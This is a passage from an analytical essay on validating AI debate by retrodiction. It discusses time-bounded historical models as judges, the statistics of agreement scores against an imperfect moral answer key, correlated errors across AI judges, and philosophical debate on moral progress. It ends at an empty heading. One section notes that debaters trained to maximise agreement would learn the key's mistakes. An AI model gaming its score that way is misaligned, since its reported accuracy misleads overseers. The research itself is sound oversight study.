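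The historian attributes part of the problem to the etiquette manuals used to train Talkie, which made it respond in a late Victorian manner even though it was also trained on plenty of text from the 1920s. The phrasing of requests also affected the output. When the historian used more modern phrasing to ask for a poem, the result seemed to come from the 1920s, while older phrasing produced older verse. Rewording a debate question may therefore also change which period the judge's answers reflect.

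### Whose past the models contain

Time-bounded models learn from what people printed and libraries kept. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's collection of 136,302 documents, 37% are parliamentary or legal, and male pronouns outnumber female ones by about five to one. When the historian asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, the personas in their answers were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. The Ranke-4B project describes its 1913 model as a way to interview "educated individuals", according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?*.

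In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's time-bounded model, the word "progress" sits close to "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", while in a modern model it sits close to "improvement" and "invention". The difference is good evidence that old attitudes survive in a time-bounded model, but not of how common they were among people who never published anything. A judge with these associations might reject a proposal that most people of the time would have supported.

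Hindsight can also affect the choice of texts. Later generations decided which authors to reprint, preserve and scan, and they may have favored those whose causes won. A collection could then overstate support for abolition even if every page in it predated the ban. Investors make a similar mistake when they test a strategy on the past prices of companies in today's stock index, which leaves out the companies that failed.

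The historian proposes building simulated people from wills, parish registers and court testimony, then having a thousand of them debate whether France should overthrow its monarchy. This would include peasants and day laborers whom the printed record neglects. But the model would still have to supply their opinions, because a parish register records a baptism, not what the parents thought of the king. The historian expects such a debate to produce structured speculation about what might have happened, and any simulated judge's verdict is also speculation of this kind.

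### Old models make weak debaters

An experimenter who wants to keep later knowledge out of a debate has to restrict the debaters as well as the judge. If two modern models argue before a judge model with a 1913 training cutoff, they can bring in the later knowledge that its training left out. *Time Machine Experiments* makes a similar point about its own method, saying that the time limit has to hold for the whole system people use, including its prompts and search tools.

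Using time-bounded models as debaters would avoid this, but they aren't very good at reasoning. On a set of hard grade-school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%, Luo and colleagues measured 27.9% for TypewriterLM and 35.6% for Talkie. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6%. Some of the gap on such tests comes from the questions being in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday-reasoning questions in the style of 1800, Talkie's score rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But even Qwen3-4B is far weaker than the models people would want to supervise through debate.

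A long exchange would be especially difficult. *Time Machine Experiments* is built around short prediction tasks partly because Talkie is less able to stay coherent over a long conversation. A judge who loses track of the argument can't reward a debater for exposing a contradiction.

Better historical models may be possible. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be a poor substitute for the strongest current models. If a weak debater failed to persuade a judge from 1913, a stronger one might still have succeeded, and if the weak debater won, a stronger opponent might have rebutted its argument.

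## What an agreement score can and cannot measure

Suppose an experimenter keeps all later knowledge out of the debates, fixes every wording in advance, and runs 100 cases. The debate's verdict matches the answer key in 80 of them, so the agreement score is 0.8. To work out how often the debate was right, the experimenter also needs to know how often the answer key was right.

Assume that each question has a correct yes-or-no answer, whatever anyone thinks of it. Let *d* be the debate's accuracy, the share of cases in which its verdict is correct. Let *v* be the accuracy of present values, the share of cases in which the answer key is correct. Let *A* be the agreement score, the only one of the three that the experimenter can observe.

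### If the errors are independent

On a yes-or-no question, two verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, a mistake in the answer key tells you nothing about whether the debate also got that case wrong. Both are then right in a share *dv* of the cases and both wrong in a share (1 − *d*)(1 − *v*), so

*A* = *dv* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *v*).

Solving for *d* gives

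*d* = (*A* + *v* − 1) / (2*v* − 1).

With *A* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.9, *d* is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. The debate is more accurate than its score because some of the mismatches are the key's mistakes. With *v* = 0.8, *d* is 1, so the debate would have to be perfect. With *v* = 0.7, the formula gives 1.25, which is impossible. If the debate's errors were independent of the key's, it would be expected to match a key of that quality at most 70% of the time. Unless the extra matches were luck, the debate must have repeated some of the key's mistakes.

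The less you trust present values, the more accurate the debate appears, until the formula no longer gives a possible value for *d*. The formula also gives the same *A* if you replace *d* with 1 − *d* and *v* with 1 − *v*. A score of 0.8 therefore fits a debate that is right 87.5% of the time and an answer key that is right 90% of the time, but it fits 12.5% and 10% equally well. To rule out the second pair, you have to assume that present values do better than chance, and someone who thinks that moral history is a random walk may not accept that.

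### If the errors may be related

Even without assuming independence, we can set limits on *d* by counting. The debate and the key disagree on 20 of the 100 cases, and exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement. If *v* is 0.9, the key is wrong on 10 cases. At best for the debate, all 10 are among the disagreements, so the debate is right on those and wrong on the other 10 disagreements, for an accuracy of 90%. At worst, the debate agrees with the key on all 10, so it shares those mistakes and is also wrong in all 20 disagreements, for an accuracy of 70%.

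More generally, let *s* be the share of cases that both get wrong. The key alone is wrong in 1 − *v* − *s*. The debate alone is wrong in the remaining disagreements, which make up *v* − *A* + *s*. Subtracting all the debate's errors from 1 gives

*d* = 1 + *A* − *v* − 2*s*.

None of these shares can be negative, and *s* can't exceed *A*, because two wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no question always match. Putting the smallest and largest possible values of *s* into the equation gives

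|*A* + *v* − 1| ≤ *d* ≤ 1 − |*A* − *v*|.

For an agreement score of 0.8, the results are:

| Accuracy of present values (*v*) | Debate's accuracy if errors are independent | Debate's accuracy with no assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | Impossible | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 0.6 | Impossible | 0.40 to 0.80 |

Two people can look at the same 80 matches and reach very different conclusions. Someone who thinks present values are right 90% of the time can be sure that the debate was right at least 70% of the time. Someone who thinks they are right only 60% of the time can't rule out that the debate did worse than a coin flip. The agreement score can't settle their dispute, which is about how far to trust present values. Without a figure for *v*, *d* could be anything from 0 to 1.

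Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives similar limits for medical tests, treating sick and healthy patients separately. In one example, the reference test is right 90% of the time and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time, so the new test's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

Obradović also considers tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference test makes a mistake, the new test is more likely than not to make the same one. This assumption lowers the top of the range in the example from 100% to 90%. For the debates, it means that *s* is at least half of 1 − *v*. The equation above then gives *d* ≤ *A*, so the debate's accuracy can be no higher than its agreement score. The assumption seems reasonable for AI debate, since both leakage and incorporation bias would lead the debate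 to repeat the key's mistakes.

A COVID-19 test shows how much this can matter. In its manufacturer's study, a rapid antigen test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found. But PCR misses some infections too, often because the swab picked up no virus, and a second swab from the same place will probably miss them as well. Assuming PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm, Obradović estimates that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

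### A perfect debate would lose marks

If *d* is 1, the formula reduces to *A* = *v*. Even a debate that was always right would lose marks wherever present values are wrong, as in the earlier example about eating meat.

Suppose again that the key is right on 90 of 100 cases. A perfect protocol scores 90. A protocol that repeats present opinion scores 100, though it is wrong on 10 cases. A third protocol gets those 10 cases right but makes 5 mistakes elsewhere. It scores 85, the lowest of the three, although it is right on 95 cases and the protocol that scores 100 is right on only 90. If developers trained debaters to raise their agreement scores, the debaters could score above 90 only by learning some of the key's mistakes.

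Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this effect when they used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. More accurate models scored too low because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. The researchers could detect these errors only because they also had the correct answers.

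The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with an accepted reference standard. When none exists, it recommends that researchers do the same arithmetic but report the results as "percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. By that rule, the sensitivities and specificities of debate protocols calculated from today's verdicts are rates of agreement with those verdicts.

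If researchers reread only the debates that disagreed with the key, and corrected the key wherever the debate was convincing, the score could only rise, because every correction would turn a mismatch into a match. Errors shared by the debate and the key would remain, because nobody would recheck the cases on which they agreed. Medical researchers have tried something similar, using a further test to settle the cases on which two tests disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, reports that experts generally advise against this because it gives biased results.

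### How medicine copes without a perfect reference

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues' review includes formulas that correct for a reference test's known errors. The formula for *d* is a simple version of these, and it can't be used without *v*. Another approach estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing which patients are ill. In one group of patients, the results fall into four combinations: both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of patients who are ill. A second group of patients provides three more independent numbers and adds only one unknown, the share who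 are ill in that group, which gives six numbers for six unknowns.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. Without using any confirmed diagnoses, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in another study, which had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture.

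A third test can replace the second group of patients. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of patients who are ill.

In a moral version, the two tests could be the debate and present opinion, and approving a proposal would count as a positive result. The experimenter would need two lists of proposals that differed in how many deserved approval, such as bills that passed and petitions that failed, but wouldn't need to know how many did in either list. Alternatively, the experimenter could use a single list and add a third test, such as a panel of philosophers or a separate AI model.

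The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups, but present opinion may well be more reliable on famous laws than on forgotten petitions. The method also requires the tests' errors to be independent among cases with the same true answer. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less clearly true of their own example, the Mantoux and Tine tests, because later researchers have suspected that both make the same mistakes, since both depend on the body's reaction to tuberculin.

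Present opinion, a modern AI judge and a panel of living philosophers all come from the same culture. If all three only reflected that culture's values, they would always agree, and their calculated accuracy would be 100%, even if the culture was wrong about a third of the cases.

Some cases may also be hard for everyone. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) that several tests may miss the same mild infection because mild infections are hard to detect. Similarly, judges from unrelated traditions might all overlook a wrong whose victims are out of sight. Their errors would then be related even though none had influenced the others.

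### Can the verdicts reveal shared errors?

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) examined whether standard checks can detect related errors. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of conditions. The checks identified the right pair of tests only 10–12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other pair 50–65% of the time. The method typically overestimated the sensitivity of the related tests by about 9 percentage points.

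More elaborate models allow for related errors, but researchers usually have to specify which tests are related. In their 2026 follow-up, *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues got promising but variable results when they specified the relationships correctly. A model that had to infer the relationships often had problems when they were complex. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe cases in which models with different assumptions fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy.

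Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove more generally that AI models' answers to yes-or-no questions give no information by themselves about how often the true answer is yes, if the models' errors may be related in any way. In the proof, the models produce the same pattern of answers whether the true answer is yes or no, so the pattern is consistent with any share of true yeses, from none to all.

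Chen and colleagues get useful limits by using outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose a panel approves 60% of a list of proposals, and earlier checks showed that it approves at least 90% of good proposals and rejects at least 80% of bad ones. Their formula then puts the share of good proposals between 50% and 67%. Someone labeling toxic comments can do such checks on a sample that people have carefully reviewed. For moral proposals, the checks would need cases whose correct answers we already knew.

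### Models make the same mistakes

Using AI models from rival companies may not give an experimenter independent verdicts, because models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after allowing for which company made them.

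Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of such models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

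Newer models may be even more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

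Studies of other subjects found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

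On moral questions, researchers can measure how similar AI models' opinions are, but not whether the models share errors. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values of ten leading models and found correlations above 0.85 between most pairs, while people varied much more. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten common values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned when explaining their moral judgments, but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. The models' values were close to the most common human judgments.

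Perhaps the models agree because they are right. But a judge that leans toward majority opinion will also tend to share the mistakes of an answer key drawn from it. If *c* is the correlation between the debate's errors and the key's, the first formula becomes

*A* = *dv* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *v*) + 2*c*√(*d*(1 − *d*)*v*(1 − *v*)).

With *A* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.9, independent errors gave an accuracy of 0.875. A correlation *c* of 0.3 lowers this to about 0.78, and 0.5 lowers it to about 0.70, almost the lowest possible value. Nobody has measured *c* for moral debates, and measuring it would require knowing which verdicts were mistakes. The correlations between AI judges at least show that values this large are realistic.

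### Twelve cases are too few

This section has so far treated the agreement score as exact, but a real test would probably have far fewer than 100 cases. Suppose a protocol matches the key in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement runs from roughly 52% to 98%. If the true rate were 52%, the protocol would still match at least 10 of the 12 about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98%, the protocol would match 10 or fewer about equally often.

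This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty about the key. Even if everyone accepted that *v* was 0.9, an agreement rate between 52% and 98% would put the debate's accuracy anywhere from 42% to 100%.

Adding judges to the same cases does little to reduce the uncertainty in an agreement score. If ten AI judges each heard the 12 debates and 100 of the 120 verdicts matched, treating every verdict as independent would give an interval of roughly 75% to 90%. That interval would be too narrow, because there would still be only 12 cases and the judges would tend to get the same ones wrong. On one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each comparison once.

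More cases would make the agreement score more precise. With 1,000 matches in 1,200 cases, the interval would shrink to about 81–85%. But a larger sample does not reduce bias, as the FDA warns about medical studies. With *v* at 0.9 and no assumption about shared errors, the debate's accuracy could still be anywhere from 71% to 95%.

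## Whether present values can be evidence of moral truth

Every estimate of the debate's accuracy so far has depended on *v*, the accuracy of present values, and nobody has a figure for it. A weather forecaster's accuracy is much easier to find, because someone with no training in meteorology can check each forecast against the next day's weather. No similar observation can show whether the present verdict on the slave trade is correct.

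### Why a moral track record is hard to check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that this lack prevents us from identifying moral experts. She grants that some people may be far better than others at answering moral questions, but says we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" for finding out who they are. Sherman (2014) quotes the passage in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* but disputes her conclusion.

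The people who most need a moral expert are the least able to recognize one. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that two physicists can check each other's claims, while a layperson has to trust claims she can't fully verify. A judge in an AI debate is in much the same position.

A retrodiction test is meant to give debate a track record, which is usually the best guide a layperson has. But Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that a track record helps only people who can tell successes from failures. Anyone can see whether a mechanic fixed the car. Most people can't assess particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if laypeople can't test it either directly or through another field that relies on it, and names morality and aesthetics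 as likely examples.

On a cognitive island, people with fairly sound judgment can still find good advisers, but "a KKK member is probably going to pick a bad advisor", whose advice will strengthen the beliefs that led to the choice. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that people can end up in one without being lazy or dishonest.

Suppose planters in Jamaica in 1788 could have tested AI debate. They would have listed the moral questions they considered settled, run debates on them, and kept the protocol whose results most often matched their own answers. Debates under that protocol would probably have ended in favor of the slave trade. The planters would have followed the same steps as a careful experimenter today and become more confident in a terrible mistake.

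McGrath's argument is narrower than this, because it concerns beliefs that people still dispute. She allows that we can be fairly confident where nearly everyone agrees, and hardly anyone now defends the slave trade. But that agreement is among people alive today. Sherman discusses David Killoren's suggestion that, if we gave past people's opinions equal weight, most of our moral peers might have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, because the world's population has grown enormously since the nineteenth century, as disapproval of slavery spread, and because surviving records come mostly from the powerful, who were most likely to profit from slavery.

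McGrath also concedes that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', which financial interests in the trade were distorting. Sherman notes that no independent check shows that money distorts moral judgment in particular. But we know that it distorts other kinds of judgment, which is good evidence that it distorts moral judgment too. A scorer needs this sort of evidence because it gives a reason to trust one side without first assuming that side was right. Someone could have used it in 1791 against the members of the Commons with West Indian connections.

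But McGrath then asks whether one side of any current moral dispute depends so clearly on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. If none does, the best reason for trusting the answer key on the slave trade doesn't apply to the disputes that people want AI debate to help with.

### Does perception have an independent check?

We can't check our eyesight without using our eyes or another sense. If a source of belief were worthless until something entirely separate had confirmed it, perception would be worthless too, and so would a weather forecaster's record, because someone has to observe the weather to check the forecasts.

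Philosophers have discussed this problem in debates about evolution and morality. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) describes arguments by Sharon Street and Richard Joyce that our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified if moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Street and Joyce argue that evolution favored beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

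Katia Vavova replies in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that such arguments may give us no grounds for doubting our moral beliefs, and that if they do, we can repair the beliefs ourselves. To show that evolution led us away from the moral truth, a critic needs some idea of what that truth is. A critic who sets aside every moral belief has no way to measure the error, while one who keeps some can use them to find and repair the faulty ones.

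In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson (2022) makes a related argument about slavery. You might have accepted slavery if you had grown up in a society that did, just as you might have believed the earth was flat if everyone around you had. Nobody concludes from this that you don't know the earth is round, and Williamson says we should hold the belief that slavery is wrong to the same ordinary standard. "Our fallibility on moral issues is quite compatible with having plenty of moral knowledge", he writes, though he supposes throughout that there are moral truths to know.

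The comparison with perception makes moral judgment look easier to check than it is. A person from any culture who misjudges the position of a wall will walk into it. Sight and touch can also contradict each other, so each partially checks the other. Moral mistakes are rarely this obvious to the person making them. Even so, the reply refutes the claim that present values are no better than guesses without a wholly independent check.

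On Williamson's account, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the believer could not easily have been wrong in a similar situation. The present belief that slavery is wrong seems safe, because only a very different society would produce the opposite belief. The belief that Prohibition was a mistake seems much less safe. If Blocker is right that the Depression turned voters against the ban, then had the crash come ten years later, people today might remember Prohibition as a public health measure. If a scorer trusted only safe verdicts, the answer key would be very short and would omit Prohibition, the best-known American example of a regretted cause.

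Williamson offers some support for how a retrodiction test is scored. We are usually more confident that a particular act was wrong than we are of any general principle that would explain why, because principles tend to have exceptions we haven't thought of. An answer key that lists verdicts on particular proposals is therefore more reliable than one that lists principles, although a proposal to change a law is much more complicated than Williamson's example of a poisoning.

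### Tests that could not fail

Some circular checks are plainly useless. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, discusses a story by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel about Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her car's gas gauge works but believes whatever it shows. When it shows a full tank, she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as another success for the gauge. After many days she decides that the gauge is reliable.

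In the story the gauge is reliable, but a broken one would have produced the same perfect record. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, writes that "acquiring justification in this way is too easy", but also warns against the opposite extreme of denying that anyone can learn from a source before knowing it is reliable. Roxanne may well know how much gas she has, but she has no evidence about the gauge's reliability.

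Titelbaum calls her procedure a no-lose investigation, one that can justify a proposition "but has no possibility of undermining it". Whether a retrodiction test is no-lose depends on which proposition it is meant to support.

An experimenter who fixes the cases and the answer key in advance can find that debate does not reach the verdicts people now accept, for example if the simulated judges approve of eugenic sterilization. But debate can't fail the test if the experimenter accepts every match, blames each mismatch on a badly instructed judge, and runs the case again. It also can't fail on Prohibition if the experimenter moves that case to the unsettled list whenever a debate approves it. And if an AI judge would condemn the slave trade after reading two blank pages, debate can't fail on that case even when the experimenter is scrupulous.

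An ordinary retrodiction test can't count against the proposition that present values are correct, because the scorer records every mismatch as an error by the debate. So matches can't count in favor of the proposition either. Someone who concludes that debate works because its results match our values, and then that our values must be correct because the results of a working method match them, repeats Roxanne's mistake with the gauge.

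Titelbaum's idea helps rule out bad tests, but a test that can be failed may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a committee of astrologers could set a difficult exam on horoscopes and fail half the candidates. Passing would show that a candidate knew what the committee thinks, but not that the candidate could predict the future.

### Consequences in people's lives

Morality may be less of an island than Nguyen suspects, because moral advice has effects that other people can see. Suppose a man estranged from his brother follows an adviser's suggestions for a year, and nothing else important in his life changes. If the brothers are on good terms again and both are happier, the advice was probably good. A neighbor who has never read any philosophy can see that, because it takes only a little moral judgment to count the reconciliation as an improvement. An adviser with many such results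 has a track record somewhat like a forecaster's.

A scorer might try the same thing with laws. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that "all moral theories, not just utilitarianism, agree that people's well-being is morally important", and in *Moral Teleology* he is sympathetic to Jeremy Evans's proposal to use a population's welfare as a stand-in for moral progress. Welfare is easier to track than progress itself, and it tends to rise along with cooperation, personal autonomy and opportunities to take part in politics. On this approach, the answer key would record how people's lives went after a law changed, regardless of what later generations thought of the change.

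Such a key could contradict present opinion, which is a good sign that it is at least partly independent of that opinion. Prohibition may be an example. Most people regard it as a mistake, but Jacks and colleagues linked its repeal to infant deaths, which is evidence in favor of the ban.

Consequences are harder to identify for a country than for the two brothers. The neighbor could assume that little else had changed, but Prohibition ended during the Great Depression. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing places that changed their laws at different times, as Jacks and colleagues did, but many proposals took effect everywhere at once or never took effect.

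A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to decide whose lives count. If the captives' welfare counts equally, the slave trade fails the test immediately, without any debate. A London judge who gave the captives no weight could look at the same consequences and approve of the trade because it filled the ports and made sugar cheap. Not everyone would accept that good results settle the matter, either. Even if sterilizing Carrie Buck had raised average welfare, many people would still think the state had no right to do it. We can therefore use consequences to check the verdict in disputes like Prohibition, where much of the disagreement was about what a law would do, but they help much less with moral blind spots, which are usually about who matters.

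### Does convergence point to moral truth?

Michael Huemer tries to support present values without relying on them. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he agrees that we can't legitimately use the beliefs our culture gave us to prove that our culture is especially wise. He appeals instead to historical trends. European murder rates fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery is now illegal in every country, and about half of all countries are democracies, up from none in 1800.

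Huemer describes all this as a movement toward liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence. He doesn't think a random walk would produce it, because the changes fit a single outlook, have kept the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. The sciences show a similar pattern. Societies at first disagreed about how the earth formed, then gradually accepted the same account once they had the evidence. He thinks the best explanation is that people have slowly been discovering that liberalism is correct.

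Debate plays a large part in Huemer's account of how this happens. In any period, a few people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries and notice some of their society's errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke, for instance, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Because these people reason better on average, Huemer expects that in public argument "the reformers will tend to come across better than their conservative opponents". Their society then moves slightly toward the reformers' views, and the next generation can notice a few more errors.

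An anti-realist can explain much of the same history without moral truths. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed the language and tactics of antislavery, and countries copied, pressured and negotiated with one another, so the changes weren't independent discoveries. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, came out of international bargaining after a war that had discredited open racism. Many societies also became richer, more industrial and more dependent on trade with strangers at about the same time, so they faced similar problems and often adopted similar rules.

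These rival explanations better account for the timing of reform. People had argued against slavery long before 1788, so recognizing that it was wrong can't explain why abolition came when it did. The growth of wage labor may explain more, because it gave employers another way to get the work done. Reasoning still has a role in the anti-realist account, since most people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who thinks it wrong to sell a neighbor has to find a relevant difference to justify selling a stranger. But people can also restore consistency by treating everyone worse, and Huemer can fairly ask why they so often chose to treat more people well.

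He also rejects the appeal to wealth. If prosperity made people liberal, the aristocrats of earlier centuries should have been liberal, but they were usually the oppressors. Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* gives some reason to doubt this reply, because wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, rich countries have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a country have about the same number of children. A rich aristocrat in a poor country is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the whole country gets rich. Hanson also questions whether opinions are less varied than they were thousands of years ago, and says we have seen "change, not convergence".

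The link with wealth can also support the opposite conclusion. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, describes an argument by Nicholas Smyth about emancipative values, a survey researchers' term for support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance. Material security, education and access to information predict these values better than a country's main religion or location does. Smyth points out that we would expect people in such conditions to do better at mathematics and science, and asks why morality should be the exception. This gives a reason to trust the values without assuming they are correct. But security may also make some beliefs less risky to hold. A comfortable person risks little by tolerating strangers, whether or not comfort has improved anyone's moral reasoning.

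*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that people can come to agree for reasons unconnected with good reasoning, so a realist has to show from the historical evidence that they agreed for the right ones. Sauer rejects this argument because he denies that there was ever much moral disagreement to overcome. He says that nearly everyone everywhere has thought that pain is bad and that cheats deserve punishment, and that most apparent moral disputes come from disagreement about nonmoral facts. If Sauer is right, a judge from 1788 already shared our basic values. A debate that won him over would have corrected his beliefs about Africans or the slave trade, or made him apply his principles consistently, without teaching him new ones.

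A retrodiction test could provide some evidence on Huemer's prediction that reformers argue better. But the anti-realist account makes the same prediction if abolitionists had the more consistent case, so a high score wouldn't favor either side. The regretted causes are more of a problem for Huemer, because he expects reformers to be unusually reflective and to include many professors and political leaders, which also describes the supporters of eugenic sterilization quite well.

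Huemer claims only that our practices are reliably better than past ones, and he allows that just a small minority of moral beliefs may amount to knowledge. If he is right about the general trend, that would justify confidence in the key's answer on slavery, but it gives no figure for the reliability of the whole list. It is also hard to say whether banning whiskey was a step toward liberalism or away from it.

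### Are claims of progress circular?

Calling the present morally better than the past sounds smug, and the reasoning looks circular because it uses present standards to judge both. One of Sauer's two answers is that we also judge old science and technology by present standards. Sauer asks, "What other criteria would we use?"

The other is that present standards didn't replace past ones at random. Sauer imagines chess players who wake up as poker players. They would have no good reason to look down on chess. But suppose instead that the rules of chess had served some people badly. Those people protest, and their society tries a few rules closer to poker, finds that they suit more people and adopts more of them. Neighboring societies copy the new rules, and only a minority wants to go back. In that case the later rules grew out of complaints about the earlier ones. He says modern biology likewise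 developed within a religious outlook that failed by its own standards.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the planters' answer key and ours are equally justified. Britain moved from slave trading to abolition partly because people inside the country objected, often on the basis of a Christianity that the planters also professed. The scorer can therefore check whether the older society could have recognized the objection as fair, as well as checking the verdict.

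But mistakes can also grow out of a society's own standards, as Holmes's argument for sterilization did. In 1919, a supporter of Prohibition could have told Sauer's story about the saloon, including the protests, the local experiments and the imitation by neighboring states. Sauer could reply that the country tried Prohibition and then reversed it, but no one could have given that reply in 1919.

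The story also includes a moral standard, since the new rules are better partly because they work for more people. Most readers will accept that standard, but a defender of hereditary privilege wouldn't. Sauer is also an anti-realist who thinks progress doesn't require mind-independent moral facts. His argument supports calling abolition an improvement, but he doesn't offer it as evidence that people have discovered the kind of moral facts Huemer believes in.

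### What a pass would mean to a realist

For a realist, a pass is evidence that debate finds moral truth, and the strength of that evidence depends on how far the realist trusts present judgment. Suppose present values are right in 90% of cases and debate's errors are independent of the answer key's. Debate will then match the key 74% of the time if it is right 80% of the time, and 50% of the time if it is right only half the time, like a coin toss. A match therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% rate over the coin toss by 0.74/0.50, or 1.48, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.26/0.50, or 0.52. Multiplying these factors over 12 cases gives the right-hand column.

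| Accuracy of present values | Effect of one match | Effect of 10 matches in 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 13.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

A realist who trusts present values will find 10 matches between those values and debate's verdicts fairly persuasive. A realist who thinks present values are no better than chance should learn nothing from the matches, and one who thinks present values are usually wrong should count the matches as evidence against debate.

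It is easy to do better than a coin toss, though. The more worrying possibility is that the protocol simply repeats present opinion, say 90% of the time. If each present value has a 0.9 chance of being correct, 10 matches in 12 are about as likely from that protocol as from the one that is right 80% of the time, so the result hardly helps to tell them apart. Twelve matches in 12 would favor the protocol that repeats opinion by about ten to one, so a realist should be more suspicious of 12 matches than of 10.

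### What a pass would mean to an anti-realist or a relativist

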